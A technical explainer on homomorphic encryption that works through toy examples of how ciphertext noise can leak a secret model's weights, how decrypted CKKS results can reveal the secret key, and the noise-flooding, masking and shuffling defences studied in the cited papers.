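Suppose the company's model has two secret weights, 5 and 1, and the patient's record is (2, 3). The hospital scales its values by 1,000 and encrypts the 2 with noise 3 and the 3 with noise −2. Its two ciphertexts therefore decrypt to 2,003 and 2,998. The company multiplies each ciphertext by its weight and adds the results, which gives a ciphertext that decrypts to:

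5·2003 + 1·2998 = 13,013

The hospital rounds this to 13,000 and reads the answer, 13. The remaining 13 is noise. (The two numbers are the same by coincidence.)

The hospital knows its own record, so the answer gives it one equation for the two weights:

2·w1 + 3·w2 = 13

This isn't enough to find them. Even if the hospital knows that the weights are positive whole numbers, they could be 5 and 1 or 2 and 3. But the noise went through the same weighted sum as the record, and the hospital also knows the noise in its own ciphertexts. It chose that noise when it encrypted the record, and if it didn't keep a copy, it can decrypt its ciphertexts and subtract the values it put in. This gives a second equation:

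3·w1 − 2·w2 = 13

Only 5 and 1 satisfy both, so the hospital learns the whole model after one query instead of the two it would have needed from the answers alone.

Real schemes make this attack easier in one way. Their ciphertexts consist of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, each with its own noise, so one ciphertext can give the hospital thousands of equations.

But the equations are usually much harder to solve. Kluczniak and Santato, in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), give the noise in a product of two CKKS ciphertexts as m0·e1 + m1·e0 + e0·e1, plus a term that depends on the encryption parameters and the ciphertexts. Here m0 and m1 are the messages, and e0 and e1 are their noise. In a deep network, the noise from each layer goes into the next, so the final noise depends on all the weights in a complicated way. Rotations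 and bootstrapping add more noise. CKKS also leaves the noise in the decrypted answer, so the hospital would read 13.013 and could separate the answer from the noise only if it knew that the exact answer was a whole number.

Checking a guess is much easier than solving the equations, because the usual homomorphic operations involve no randomness. If the hospital suspects that the company is selling access to a public model, it can run that model on the same ciphertexts with the same keys. If the hospital is right and uses the same software, it will get exactly the ciphertext that the company sent.

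### Depth and leftover slots

Multiplication greatly increases noise, so the noise in a result is evidence of the model's depth. *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing* (Fu, Lin and Inge, 2018) suggests that a client could use this to count the layers of a secret neural network. The client would choose how much more noise its ciphertexts can tolerate and check whether the result is corrupted. If ciphertexts with room for four layers give a sensible answer and those with room for three give nonsense, the network probably has four layers. The paper doesn't test this, but it seems plausible. A client with the secret key may not need corrupted results, because it can often measure the noise in a normal one.

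A returned ciphertext can also contain partial results in slots that the client was never meant to read. The weighted sum from the first section used a record of (3, 1, 0, 2) and weights of (2, 5, 1, 4). That example had four slots, and all of them ended up holding the score, 19. Real ciphertexts have far more slots than most records need. With eight slots, four of them empty, the same steps give:

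| Step | Slots |
|---|---|
| Multiply by the weights | 6, 5, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rotate by two and add | 6, 13, 0, 8, 0, 0, 6, 5 |
| Rotate by one and add | 19, 13, 8, 8, 0, 6, 11, 11 |

The score is in the first slot, but the hospital decrypts all eight. The 6 in the sixth slot is the first weight times 3, so that weight is 2. The 11 in the seventh slot is 6 plus the second weight times 1, so the second weight is 5. The 8 in the fourth slot is the last weight times 2, so the last weight is 4. Only the third weight is still secret, because the patient's third value was 0.

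*Data-driven control on encrypted data* (Alexandru, Tsiamis and Pappas, 2020) describes this problem in a system that controls a building's heating under encryption. The paper calls the leftover values "junk elements" and suggests two ways to hide them. The server can multiply the result by a vector with a 1 in the answer's slot and 0 elsewhere, which adds one level to the multiplicative depth. It can also add large random numbers to the other slots, which may require larger parameters.

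The company has to deal with the slots and the noise separately. Zeroing the junk slots leaves noise that still depends on the weights. Adding noise doesn't hide the partial results in those slots, because they are messages, like the score, and any noise small enough to leave the score readable leaves them readable too.

### Removing the traces

The company has to hide another part of the ciphertext besides the noise. A ciphertext is a pair (b, a), and the company's operations change a in the same way as the message. If the hospital's two ciphertexts had a = 312 and a = 845, the result has a = 5·312 + 1·845 = 2405, which also reveals the weights.

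To hide this, the company makes a fresh encryption of zero with the hospital's public key and adds it to the result. The answer stays the same, but a is now random.

The company can then hide the noise by adding a large random number to b, which is called noise flooding. Suppose it picks a number between −400 and 400 and gets 286. (The encryption of zero also adds a little noise, which this example ignores.) The hospital decrypts the result and gets 13,299. It still reads the answer as 13, but the leftover noise is now 299.

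Weights of 2 and 3 would have given the same answer with noise of 0 instead of 13. After flooding, the hospital can rule those weights out only if it sees noise above 400, which happens for 13 of the 801 possible random numbers, or 1.6 percent of the time. That is still far too often for a cryptographic guarantee. The company could use larger random numbers, but in this example the total noise has to stay below 500, or the hospital will read the wrong answer. To make room for more noise, the hospital would have to scale its values by more than 1,000, which requires larger and slower ciphertexts.

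Fu and colleagues also describe a method by Ducas and Stehlé that needs much less noise. The server adds a moderate amount, reduces the noise by bootstrapping, and repeats these steps several times. Each round makes it less likely that the hospital can tell two models apart. If the chance is 1.6 percent after one round, it falls to about 0.03 percent after two. The repeated bootstrapping makes the method slow.

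In another approach, re-randomised computation, the server adds fresh randomness during the computation, so the final noise no longer depends on the function. Kluczniak and Santato note that all these methods were designed for exact schemes, which round the noise away, and that nobody had formally studied circuit privacy for CKKS.

The two parties can also decrypt the result together, in a protocol where the company supplies the ciphertext and the hospital supplies the key. The hospital then gets the answer without seeing the ciphertext. This requires extra messages, and it doesn't fully solve the problem for CKKS, because the decrypted answer still contains the noise.

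### The price of flooding

In *XONN*, Riazi, Samragh and colleagues (2019) estimated how much flooding would slow Gazelle, an interactive system in which the client decrypts a masked result after every layer. Gazelle's designers had proposed ways to achieve circuit privacy but left them out of their implementation, so Riazi and colleagues adjusted its published times to compare it fairly with XONN, their own system.

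They calculated that Gazelle's ciphertext modulus, the number at which its arithmetic wraps around, would have to grow from 60 bits to 180. For security, its polynomials would then need 8,192 coefficients instead of 2,048. The time for some homomorphic operations is proportional to the number of bits in the modulus, so these would take 3 times as long. Others would take about 3.6 times as long, because their time also depends on the logarithm of the number of coefficients, which rises from 11 to 13.

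The effect on the total running time is smaller, because Gazelle does much of its work without homomorphic encryption:

| Network | Without flooding | With flooding (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.81 s | 1.16–1.27 s |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 12.9 s | 15.48–16.25 s |

These figures are estimates from a competing system, not measurements. But the reasoning is simple, and Riazi and colleagues used the lower figure for each network in their comparisons. In a system that does everything under homomorphic encryption, the slowdown would apply to the whole computation.

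Many developers have decided to avoid this overhead. EdalatNejad and colleagues built a system that lets a client check, for example, whether a company's secret database contains chemicals similar to its own. Their security proof requires circuit privacy, but they left any defence against leakage through noise out of their implementation because of the overhead. They report that neither Lattigo, the library they used, nor Microsoft SEAL offered circuit privacy in 2022.

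TFHE, a scheme known for fast bootstrapping, doesn't have circuit privacy either. In *Circuit Privacy*, an undated thread on the forum of the encryption company Zama, a user called nmain asked whether clients could exploit this to learn a model. According to the replies, no documented attack used TFHE's noise in this way, but developers should "definitely not" use plain TFHE when the function contains secret information. They can add a separate step to clean the ciphertexts, the subject of Hwang's (2025) talk *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation*.

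Developers should also check what a library's flooding option protects. In CKKS, flooding adds noise to decrypted results, which can stop people who see them from recovering the secret key. The key holder adds this noise during decryption, so it does not protect the model from the key holder.

### How much noise is enough?

Kluczniak and Santato give the first formal analysis of circuit privacy for CKKS. They needed a new definition because the older one requires a simulator to produce a realistic ciphertext from the exact result. In the two-weight example, a CKKS ciphertext would decrypt to 13.013, and a simulator given only 13 can't determine the remaining digits.

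Their definition compares two functions instead:

1. The attacker receives all the random numbers that will go into the keys and input ciphertexts, so it can work out the secret key and the noise in every input.
2. It chooses the inputs and two functions that give the same exact result on them.
3. The challenger encrypts the inputs, runs one of the functions and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which function it was.

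The scheme is circuit private if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance. Without flooding, the attacker always wins. For example, it could choose the record (2, 3) and the weight pairs (5, 1) and (2, 3). Both pairs give a result of 13, but the first leaves noise of 13 and the second leaves none.

Kluczniak and Santato prove that a server can meet this definition by adding a fresh encryption of zero and then enough Gaussian noise. The company has to choose the amount of noise for the noisiest function it might run, not just the one it is running. Using average-case estimates instead can be dangerous. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024) recovered secret keys from OpenFHE, another library, when the flooding noise was set this way.

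They also describe an attack that shows much less Gaussian noise isn't enough. A simple version uses the functions x² and x² + 10x − 100, which both give 100 when x is 10. Suppose the attacker's ciphertext for 10 has noise 3, so it decrypts to 13. The first function gives 13² = 169, with noise of 69. The second gives 169 + 130 − 100 = 199, with noise of 99. The attacker calculates both noise values in advance and picks the function whose value is closer to the noise it sees.

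Flooding makes this less reliable, but the improvement is slow:

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Attacker guesses correctly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93% |
| 30 | 69% |
| 300 | 52% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% |

Security of 128 bits means, roughly, that an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps for each unit of success. Kluczniak and Santato measure success as the square of the attacker's advantage over guessing. Doubling the noise halves the advantage, so it divides success by four and adds two bits of security. Reaching 128 bits therefore takes about 64 doublings. In this example, hiding a difference of 30 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2 × 10²⁰. This is what they mean when they say that the noise must be exponential in the security parameter.

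The attack shows that no general guarantee is possible with much less Gaussian noise. But the attacker only has to distinguish between two functions that it chose itself, so this doesn't mean a hospital could extract the weights of a neural network.

In CKKS, the added noise also makes the answer less precise. For a security level of λ bits and polynomials with n coefficients, Kluczniak and Santato calculate the loss as:

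bits of precision lost = λ/2 + 3 + log₂(T) + log₂(√n)

T is the most noise that any function in the chosen class could produce. At 128 bits of security, the first two terms alone come to 67 bits. The totals for small models are larger:

| Depth of the model | Width 1 | Width 32 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 bits | 89.5 bits | 92.5 bits |
| 2 | 97.1 bits | 104.6 bits | 110.5 bits |
| 3 | 108.1 bits | 118.8 bits | 127.5 bits |

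Alexandru and colleagues' heating controller used about 50 bits for each level of its computation, so even the smallest of these amounts would make its answers useless. To keep 20 bits of precision in the smallest model, the hospital would have to scale its values by about 2¹⁰⁵. A company could reduce the loss by accepting 80 bits of security instead of 128, which lowers the first term by 24 bits.

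Kluczniak and Santato acknowledge that flooding may still reveal the depth. In their table, a model of width 1 needs about 6 million times as much noise at depth 3 as at depth 1, and the hospital could easily measure the difference. To hide the depth, the company would have to flood every result as if it came from its deepest model.

### Multi-key encryption needs flooding too

Multi-key encryption seems to avoid this problem and keep the model safe, because the hospital never has the key to the encrypted model.

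Kluczniak and Santato call this belief a "myth". The hospital still gets the sum of the ciphertext and both partial decryptions, and that sum contains the noise from the whole computation.

Their attack on the multi-key version of CKKS illustrates this. Suppose the company's secret value m is either 0 or 10, and its ciphertext has noise 2. The hospital encrypts 10 with noise 3. The server then computes m·10 − 10·m, which is 0 in both cases. But the noise is different:

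- If m = 0, the noise is 2·13 − 10·2 = 6.
- If m = 10, the noise is 12·13 − 10·12 = 36.

The hospital doesn't know the company's noise of 2, but the two cases are far apart as long as that noise is small. Noise of 4, which the company added to its partial decryption in the previous section's example, would do almost nothing to hide a gap of 30.

Kluczniak and Santato prove that a secure two-party multi-key scheme can be turned into a circuit-private one. But a secure scheme must protect the parties' inputs from someone who sees the partial decryptions, and that again takes exponential noise. For two parties and a single query, they calculate 81.1 extra bits of noise at 128-bit security. This rises to 86.1 bits for 1,024 queries, and to 90.1 if there are also 32 parties. These amounts are close to those for shallow models under a single key, so encrypting the model saves very little noise.

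Chen and colleagues' paper on their digit classifier advises only that the flooding noise should vary more than ordinary encryption noise. Kluczniak and Santato reasonably worry that developers who follow this advice will add far too little noise. This problem is separate from the flaw that Wu and colleagues found in the same scheme.

### Can a large model leak through so little noise?

EdalatNejad and colleagues argue that practical attacks through noise are limited, even without flooding. Their functions are deep and complex, which makes the noise hard to interpret, and the noise can hold much less information than the server's private data contains.

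Their encryption parameters make it possible to estimate that amount. In their smallest parameter set, a ciphertext has 8,192 coefficients and a 218-bit modulus, of which about 22 bits are for the message. That leaves at most 196 bits of noise per coefficient, or about 200 kilobytes per ciphertext. The following table uses this limit to calculate the smallest number of returned ciphertexts that could contain different secrets:

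| Secret | Size | Ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|
| The example decision tree | 186 bits | 1 |
| A layer with 2,570 weights of 32 bits | 10 kilobytes | 1 |
| One million chemical fingerprints of 166 bits | 21 megabytes | about 100 |
| A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits | 16 gigabytes | about 80,000 |

A real attack would probably need far more, because noise never encodes the secret with perfect efficiency. The argument is therefore convincing for a large, deep model that returns only its final answer, especially if the company limits the number of queries. Bootstrapping just before returning the answer should also help, because much of the remaining noise then comes from the bootstrapping.

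It is much weaker for small or shallow models. A single layer of weights fits into one ciphertext, and that ciphertext's noise is close to the simple weighted sum in the two-weight example. Interactive systems such as Gazelle have this problem even when the network is large, because the client receives a ciphertext after every layer and can study each layer separately.

A model's size also offers no protection when the client only wants to answer a narrow question. A competitor might want to know whether the company has copied a particular public model, or whether it has changed its model since last month. Each answer is a single bit, and without flooding or re-randomisation, one returned ciphertext could be enough to reveal it.

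## How decrypted results can reveal the secret key

The noise in a returned ciphertext can reveal information about the company's model to the hospital, but it can also expose the hospital's secret key. If the company sees both a ciphertext and its exact decrypted value, it can calculate the key. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that this works against CKKS, even when everyone follows the protocol.

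### Solving for the key

Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 97 and the hospital's key is s = 7. The company returns a ciphertext with b = 33 and a = 12. To decrypt it, the hospital computes b + a·s = 33 + 12·7 = 117, which wraps to 20. That 20 is the message plus the noise. CKKS doesn't round the noise away, so the hospital's software reports 20 as the answer.

The company already knows 33 and 12. If the hospital tells it the answer, only s is unknown:

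s = (20 − 33) / 12 = −13 / 12

Since −13 wraps to 84, the key is 84 / 12 = 7.

An exact scheme would prevent this by rounding away the noise. Suppose the 20 consists of a message of 18 and noise of 2. If the company saw only the 18, the same calculation would give 23, which is the wrong key. The company could try to guess the noise, but a real ciphertext contains thousands of noise values, and the company would have to guess them all at once.

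Flooding the ciphertext to hide the model doesn't protect the key. The company knows the flooded ciphertext, so it can still solve the equation for the key.

### From numbers to polynomials

In real schemes, a, b and s are polynomials, so the company has to divide by a polynomial, a. If a has an inverse, one ciphertext is enough to find the whole key. a almost always has an inverse when the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime.

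HEAAN, the first CKKS library, used a power of two instead, so the attack may need several ciphertexts. The toy scheme from the first section has the same problem, because 312 has no inverse when arithmetic wraps around at 1000. The ciphertext (219, 312) decrypts to 403, which leaves eight possible keys: 7, 132, 257 and so on. The ciphertext (383, 845) decrypts to 298, which leaves five: 7, 207, 407, 607 and 807. Only 7 is on both lists, so the key is 7.

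CKKS software also converts the decrypted polynomial into a vector of decimal numbers. The attacker has to convert this vector back and round each coefficient to the nearest whole number, which works if the conversion errors are smaller than one half. The attacker also needs the values in all the slots, so a hospital that passed on a single score would reveal much less.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib. They computed variances, logistic functions and exponentials under encryption, with parameters that should have given well over 256 bits of security. For most settings, they recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly for generating keys and doing the encrypted computation. The attack failed on very large values because the conversion errors were too big. Li and Micciancio describe a second attack for those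 cases, but it was too demanding for existing software to run.

Deeper computations didn't make the attack noticeably harder. More accurate libraries were slightly easier to attack, because they introduced fewer conversion errors.

### Who must not see the raw answer

The hospital's key is safe from this attack as long as the hospital keeps the raw answer private. The danger comes when the answer reaches someone who also has the ciphertext:

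| Arrangement | Key at risk | Who could recover it from a raw answer | What the key would open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing | The hospital's | The cloud provider | The records and the model |
| Prediction service | The hospital's | The company | The records |
| Shipped model, decrypted by the company | The company's | The hospital | The model |
| Joint key | The joint key | Anyone with the ciphertext, including the owners | Everything encrypted under the joint key |

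The hospital might have a good reason to send a decrypted prediction back to the company, such as reporting that it looks wrong. Sending it could let the company read every record the hospital had encrypted under the same key, if the company had kept the ciphertexts. Changing the key afterwards would protect only new records.

If the company and the server are separate, the company can see the answer without learning the key, unless the provider also gives it the ciphertext.

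The problem is harder to avoid with a shipped model because the hospital needs the answer. A mask doesn't help, because the hospital has both the masked ciphertext and the value that the company sends back. COPSE computes with exact bits, so the attack doesn't apply to it, but a neural network that used CKKS would need another defence.

A leaked key does more harm when many data owners share it. Li and Micciancio give the example of hospitals that upload records encrypted under one public key so that researchers can request statistics. A service might check that each request is legitimate and that the answer reveals nothing about individual patients. But a researcher who also had the ciphertext could use the answer to recover the secret key and read the whole database.

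### A security game that includes decrypted results

CKKS satisfies IND-CPA, the game from the first section in which a secret coin decides which of two messages the challenger encrypts. The attack is possible because that game doesn't give the adversary any decrypted results. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger one, IND-CPA-D, in which the D stands for decryption. The adversary still has to guess the coin, but it can now make three kinds of request, in any order:

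1. **Encrypt.** This works as in IND-CPA, but the challenger also records both messages next to the ciphertext.
2. **Compute.** The adversary chooses a function and some recorded ciphertexts. The challenger runs the function on them, returns the new ciphertext and records what the result should be for each side of the coin.
3. **Decrypt.** The adversary chooses a recorded ciphertext. The challenger decrypts it only if the two recorded messages are the same.

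The condition on decryption rules out trivial wins. If the two messages were 0 and 1, the decrypted value would reveal the coin. When they are the same, the adversary already knows the right answer, so decryption under an exact scheme reveals nothing new. Decryption under CKKS also reveals the noise, so the adversary can ask for an encryption of 0, have it decrypted, solve for the key and then decrypt everything else.

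The adversary can't submit ciphertexts it made up, so the security definition still assumes semi-honest parties. It also doesn't require the scheme to hide the model.

### Adding noise before sharing

The key holder can defend against the attack by adding fresh noise to an answer before sharing it. In the example, the hospital might add 9 to its answer and report 29. The company would then calculate (29 − 33) / 12, which is 32 when arithmetic wraps around at 97, and get the wrong key.

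Li and Micciancio told the library developers about the attack in October 2020. According to OpenFHE's undated page *Making CKKS More Secure*, the PALISADE team added Gaussian noise to decryption before the attack became public. Li then tested the new version and found that the original attack no longer worked. The test didn't prove that the noise would stop other attacks.

Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, proved that Gaussian noise can make CKKS satisfy IND-CPA-D if the key holder bases the amount of noise on the computation's worst-case error. They estimate that 128 bits of security takes about 75 bits of noise. They also describe an attack that works when the noise is much smaller, so the amount can't be greatly reduced in general.

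They suggest reducing the amount to about 45 bits by accepting 64 bits of security against purely statistical attacks. This seems reasonable because extra computing power doesn't help an attacker who has too little information.

Li and colleagues show that it is insecure to measure the actual noise in each ciphertext and add only enough noise to hide it.

### Why average-case estimates fail

The worst-case noise is usually much larger than the typical noise, so developers have an incentive to use a lower estimate. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, by Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, describes attacks that exploit such estimates in OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE.

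When a computation adds many independent ciphertexts, their noise partly cancels out, so a sum of a million ciphertexts typically has only about a thousand times as much noise as one of them. But if an attacker adds the same ciphertext to itself a million times, none of the noise cancels out, and it becomes a million times as large.

Suppose the original noise is 3. The true noise in the sum is 3,000,000, but the average-case estimate is about 3,000. Even if the hospital adds ten times that much noise, with a standard deviation of 30,000, the attacker can divide the result by a million and get 3, give or take about 0.03. The attacker can then round to get the exact noise in the original ciphertext and solve for the key. A worst-case estimate would have led the hospital to add at least a thousand times as much noise.

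An attacker can add a million copies together with about 20 doublings. Guo and colleagues used 2⁵⁷ copies and recovered the key from a single shared result in all 100 trials. The encrypted computation took 2.7 seconds, and the whole attack took just over a minute. Raising OpenFHE's security setting would not have helped much, because the attacker needs only about one more doubling for each extra bit.

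HElib lets users estimate noise from test runs. This practice has been criticised because an attacker can choose a computation much noisier than the tests.

### Rounding, and attacks on exact schemes

Another defence is to round off the digits that contain noise. *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Nürnberger, 2024) proposes a version of CKKS that does this. The rounding has to be reliable, because if the true answer is close to a rounding boundary, the noise can determine whether it is rounded up or down, and the rounded answer then reveals something about the noise.

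Exact schemes can have a similar problem. Li and Micciancio proved that IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D are equivalent for exact schemes, but their proof assumes that decryption almost never fails. Many implementations use parameters that make them faster but allow a noticeable failure rate. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks now exist on exact schemes with such parameters.

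In the toy scheme from the first section, a decryption failure can reveal the key. The scheme's arithmetic wraps around at 1000, and decryption fails when the noise reaches 50. Suppose the ciphertext (812, 313) encrypts 0 with noise 3. If the company adds up 16 copies, the noise is 48 and the hospital correctly reads 0. With 17 copies, the noise is 51 and the hospital reads 1. If the company learns both answers, it knows the original noise was 3 and can solve 812 + 313·s = 3 to get s = 7.

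Software that tracked worst-case noise would not have added so many copies. Exact schemes are therefore safe from this attack only if their parameters make failures extremely unlikely for every computation the server might run.

### Setting parameters for an application

Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) responded to what they call "a lot of confusion" about how to use CKKS securely. They argue that the libraries are safe when developers set the parameters for their intended application. IND-CPA-D lets the adversary choose any function, but a hospital that uses one diagnostic model doesn't need protection against functions it will never allow.

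This is a good argument for a fixed model, provided the description of the application covers its inputs as well as its function. Guo and colleagues used the same function to estimate the noise and to carry out their main attack, so a developer also has to consider whether the same ciphertext could appear more than once. The hospital also has to trust the server to run the agreed computation.

The libraries have taken different approaches. According to OpenFHE's page, CKKS needs extra protection when users publish results or share them with anyone they don't completely trust. Guo and colleagues reported that, as of 2024, SEAL didn't allow users to share any decrypted results, while HElib and HEAAN had not adopted the noise levels from the 2022 proof. *HE-OFT* shows that practice in 2026 can still fall well short of what that proof requires.

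### Repeated queries to a shared model

In *HE-OFT*, several clients train a model together and keep it encrypted under a joint key. To use it, a client sends an encrypted query to the server. The other clients then help convert the encrypted answer so that the querying client can decrypt it with its own key. Each helper adds some noise to its contribution.

According to the paper, a client can remove this noise by repeating a query and averaging the results. The server's computation involves no randomness, so the same encrypted query always produces the same encrypted answer, and only the added noise changes. In the modulo-97 example, five repeats might give 29, 14, 23, 12 and 22. None of these alone reveals the key, but their average, 20, does.

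A client colluding with the server would have both the ciphertext and the decrypted results, so the two could recover the joint key and read every client's contribution and the trained model. They could do this within the protocol, because it allows clients to repeat queries. Returning only a label doesn't prevent the attack, because the client performs the last step of decryption and sees the noisy value.

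The number of repeats needed depends on σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging k answers reduces the standard deviation to σ/√k. For rounding to work in all 32,768 coefficients, the standard deviation has to fall to about one ninth, which takes about 81σ² repeats. With the paper's settings and ten clients, that is roughly 500,000 repeats. At the fastest reported speed of 56 seconds per query, running them one after another would take almost a year, but a server with more hardware could run them in parallel.

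*HE-OFT* recommends two defences. The first is to reject duplicate queries. A client could disguise a repeat by encrypting it again, but the new ciphertext would have different noise, so the client couldn't simply average the answers. The system still needs enough noise for the total number of queries, and clients need to change keys when they reach the limit.

The second defence is to increase the noise to about 2²⁵. This would raise the number of repeats to around 10¹⁷, but the answers would still be readable because the system scales its values by 2⁴⁵. In a test of 150 answers, every label was correct.

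Even this doesn't meet the condition in the paper's security proof. The added noise would have to be about 2⁶⁴ times as large as the noise already in the ciphertext, which would erase the answer. The proof therefore doesn't cover the system as built, and the paper leaves open whether an attacker could exploit the difference. Larger parameters would let the system meet the condition but make every query slower.

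### A machine-checked proof

Lee and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to check the central argument for adding noise at decryption. They proved that an attacker's chance of winning the IND-CPA-D game is at most its chance of winning an ordinary IND-CPA game plus

√(q·n) / (2γ)

Here q is the number of decrypted results the attacker sees, n is the number of coordinates in each result, and γ is the ratio of the added noise to the worst-case error.

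The square root of q matters a great deal in practice. Lee and colleagues obtain it by adding up the KL divergence, which measures how much each result reveals, and converting the total into a probability only once. This works even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. A simpler proof would calculate the risk from one result and multiply it by q.

Suppose a hospital shares about a million results (2²⁰), each with 65,536 coordinates, and wants the extra risk to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. The simpler proof requires γ to be 2⁶⁷. With the square root, 2⁵⁷ is enough, so every answer keeps 10 more bits of precision.

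The formula counts repeated queries like any others, so it also covers averaging. But it applies only if the worst-case error is correct, so it does not protect a library that uses average-case estimates. Lee and colleagues also assume that the scheme's error never exceeds its bound. They have not yet verified that CKKS meets their conditions, or extended the proof to systems like *HE-OFT* in which several parties decrypt together.

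## Values left exposed to make inference faster

Some systems make inference faster by having the hospital decrypt results after every layer of a neural network, not just at the end, which puts the company's model at risk. The hospital can also put its own key at risk if it shares decrypted results.

These systems exist because encrypted inference is slow on nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weighted sums take relatively little computation, because the server only multiplies ciphertexts by known weights. But the polynomials that approximate ReLU in CKKS require multiplying ciphertexts together many times, so the server has to bootstrap repeatedly. TFHE can compute ReLU exactly, but it needs at least one bootstrapping operation per value.

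In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025) measured running times in Orion, a CKKS system. Bootstrapping took 63 to 82 percent of the time on three image networks. ResNet-20, a small network, took 14 minutes to process one tiny colour image, and the larger ResNet-34 took three hours to process a photograph.

Safhire avoids bootstrapping. The server computes a weighted sum on ciphertexts and sends the result to the client, which decrypts it, applies ReLU and encrypts it again. The new ciphertext has only fresh noise, so the noise never builds up. With 12-bit numbers and a slow connection, Safhire took 131 seconds for the tiny image. Its accuracy was 89.6 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for Orion. The client does little computing, but it has to stay online and exchange ciphertexts with the server for every layer.

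### When the client sees the real values

Suppose one layer of the company's network has two inputs and two outputs, with these weights:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 | −2 |
| Second output | 1 | 4 |

For the record (2, 5), the server computes 3·2 − 2·5 = −4 and 1·2 + 4·5 = 22 under encryption. The hospital decrypts (−4, 22), applies ReLU to get (0, 22), encrypts the result and sends it back for the next layer, so the server sees only ciphertexts.

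But the hospital now has an equation for each output. If it also runs the record (1, 1), it decrypts (1, 5) and has two equations for the first output's weights:

2·w1 + 5·w2 = −4

w1 + w2 = 1

The only solution is 3 and −2. The second output works the same way, so two ordinary records reveal the whole layer.

The same method works at every depth. The hospital knows the input to the second layer because it computed that input itself, and it decrypts the second layer's output. It can therefore recover a deep network by solving a separate linear problem for each layer, whereas working the network out from its final answers would be hard. A layer with d inputs and a bias, which is a constant added to each output, has d + 1 unknowns per output, so d + 1 sufficiently different inputs are enough to solve for them.

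*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* uses this design for DNAGPT, a model that reads DNA sequences. The server does the weighted sums, and the client computes the nonlinear functions exactly. One sequence of 600 DNA letters took 6,683 seconds (1.86 hours) on one graphics processor, without network delays. The client's work, done on an ordinary processor, took 14.5 percent of the encrypted evaluation time. A version without client help completed one of the model's 12 blocks but needed more than 80 gigabytes of graphics memory to continue.

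The study states the tradeoff explicitly: "Model confidentiality is not claimed." Keeping the weights on the server is an operational choice that may discourage casual copying but won't stop a determined client. DNAGPT is public, so the experiment put no secret weights at risk.

By a rough estimate that is not in the study, a client could collect enough data to copy a secret model of this kind in about nine days. Across one block, the change in each hidden value is a weighted sum of 12,288 numbers that the client can calculate from what it decrypts (768 for each of 12 attention heads, plus 3,072 from the activation function). Each token gives one equation and an input has 103 tokens, so about 120 varied inputs, at 1.86 hours each, would be enough to find the weights. Every input passes through all the blocks, so the same inputs would provide the equations for the whole model.

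### Masking the values

*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) keeps the division of work but hides the intermediate values from the client. The server adds a random number to each value before the client decrypts it.

In the two-by-two example, suppose arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −4 becomes 96. One layer then works like this:

1. The server computes an encrypted (96, 22) and adds a random mask, say (37, 81).
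2. The hospital decrypts (33, 3). The mask could have been any pair of numbers, so these values tell it nothing about the layer's output.
3. The two parties run a garbled circuit. The hospital puts in (33, 3) and the server puts in its mask and a new one, say (58, 90). The circuit removes the old mask, applies ReLU to get (0, 22) and adds the new mask.
4. The hospital receives (58, 12). It encrypts these numbers and sends them to the server, which subtracts the new mask under encryption and starts the next layer with an encrypted (0, 22).

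Riazi and colleagues explain how a garbled circuit keeps both inputs secret. One party writes the function as a circuit of simple gates and picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it makes a table of four encrypted rows, one for each combination of inputs. The other party gets one label per input wire, which lets it decrypt one row of each table and get the label for the gate's output. It works through the circuit this way without knowing which bits the labels stand for, and learns what the final labels mean only at the end.

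Neither party sees an unmasked intermediate value in Gazelle. The hospital can still learn the number of layers and how many values each one has, but the protocol hides the kernel sizes and whether a layer is convolutional or fully connected. The company also has to hide the noise in each ciphertext. The disadvantage of masking is the traffic that garbled circuits create. Gazelle exchanged about 0.3 gigabytes for one small colour image, not counting the preparation it could do in advance.

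*Privacy-Preserving Encrypted Low-Dose CT Denoising* (Yang, Huangfu et al., 2023) avoids garbled circuits by masking values with multiplication instead of addition. The server multiplies each encrypted value by a random number, and the client, here a hospital, decrypts the product and reports whether it is positive or negative. If the values are −4 and 22 and the masks are −7 and 3, the hospital decrypts 28 and 66 and reports that both are positive. Because the first mask was negative, the server can infer that the first value is also negative and that ReLU should set it to 0.

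This leaks information to both sides. The server learns the sign of every hidden value. In the example, it learns that 3·x1 is less than 2·x2, and a wide layer gives it many such comparisons about the patient's scan. Yang and colleagues argue that the signs contain too little information to reconstruct the values, but don't prove it.

The client can also learn about the model by repeating a query. The encryption scheme that Yang and colleagues use requires the masks to be whole numbers, so with new masks each time the client might see 28, −12 and −20. All are multiples of 4, which suggests that the hidden value is 4 or −4. Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn the last layer from masked values, and that attack failed, but they didn't test this attack.

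### Shuffling the values

As a defence, Safhire shuffles the outputs of every layer except the last. ReLU treats every value separately, so the client can apply it to the shuffled values, and the server reverses the shuffle before the next layer. The last layer's outputs stay in order because the client has to know which score belongs to which class.

For the record (2, 5), the designs compare as follows:

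| Design | What the client decrypts | What the server learns about the record |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −4, 22 | Nothing |
| Random number added (Gazelle) | 33, 3 | Nothing |
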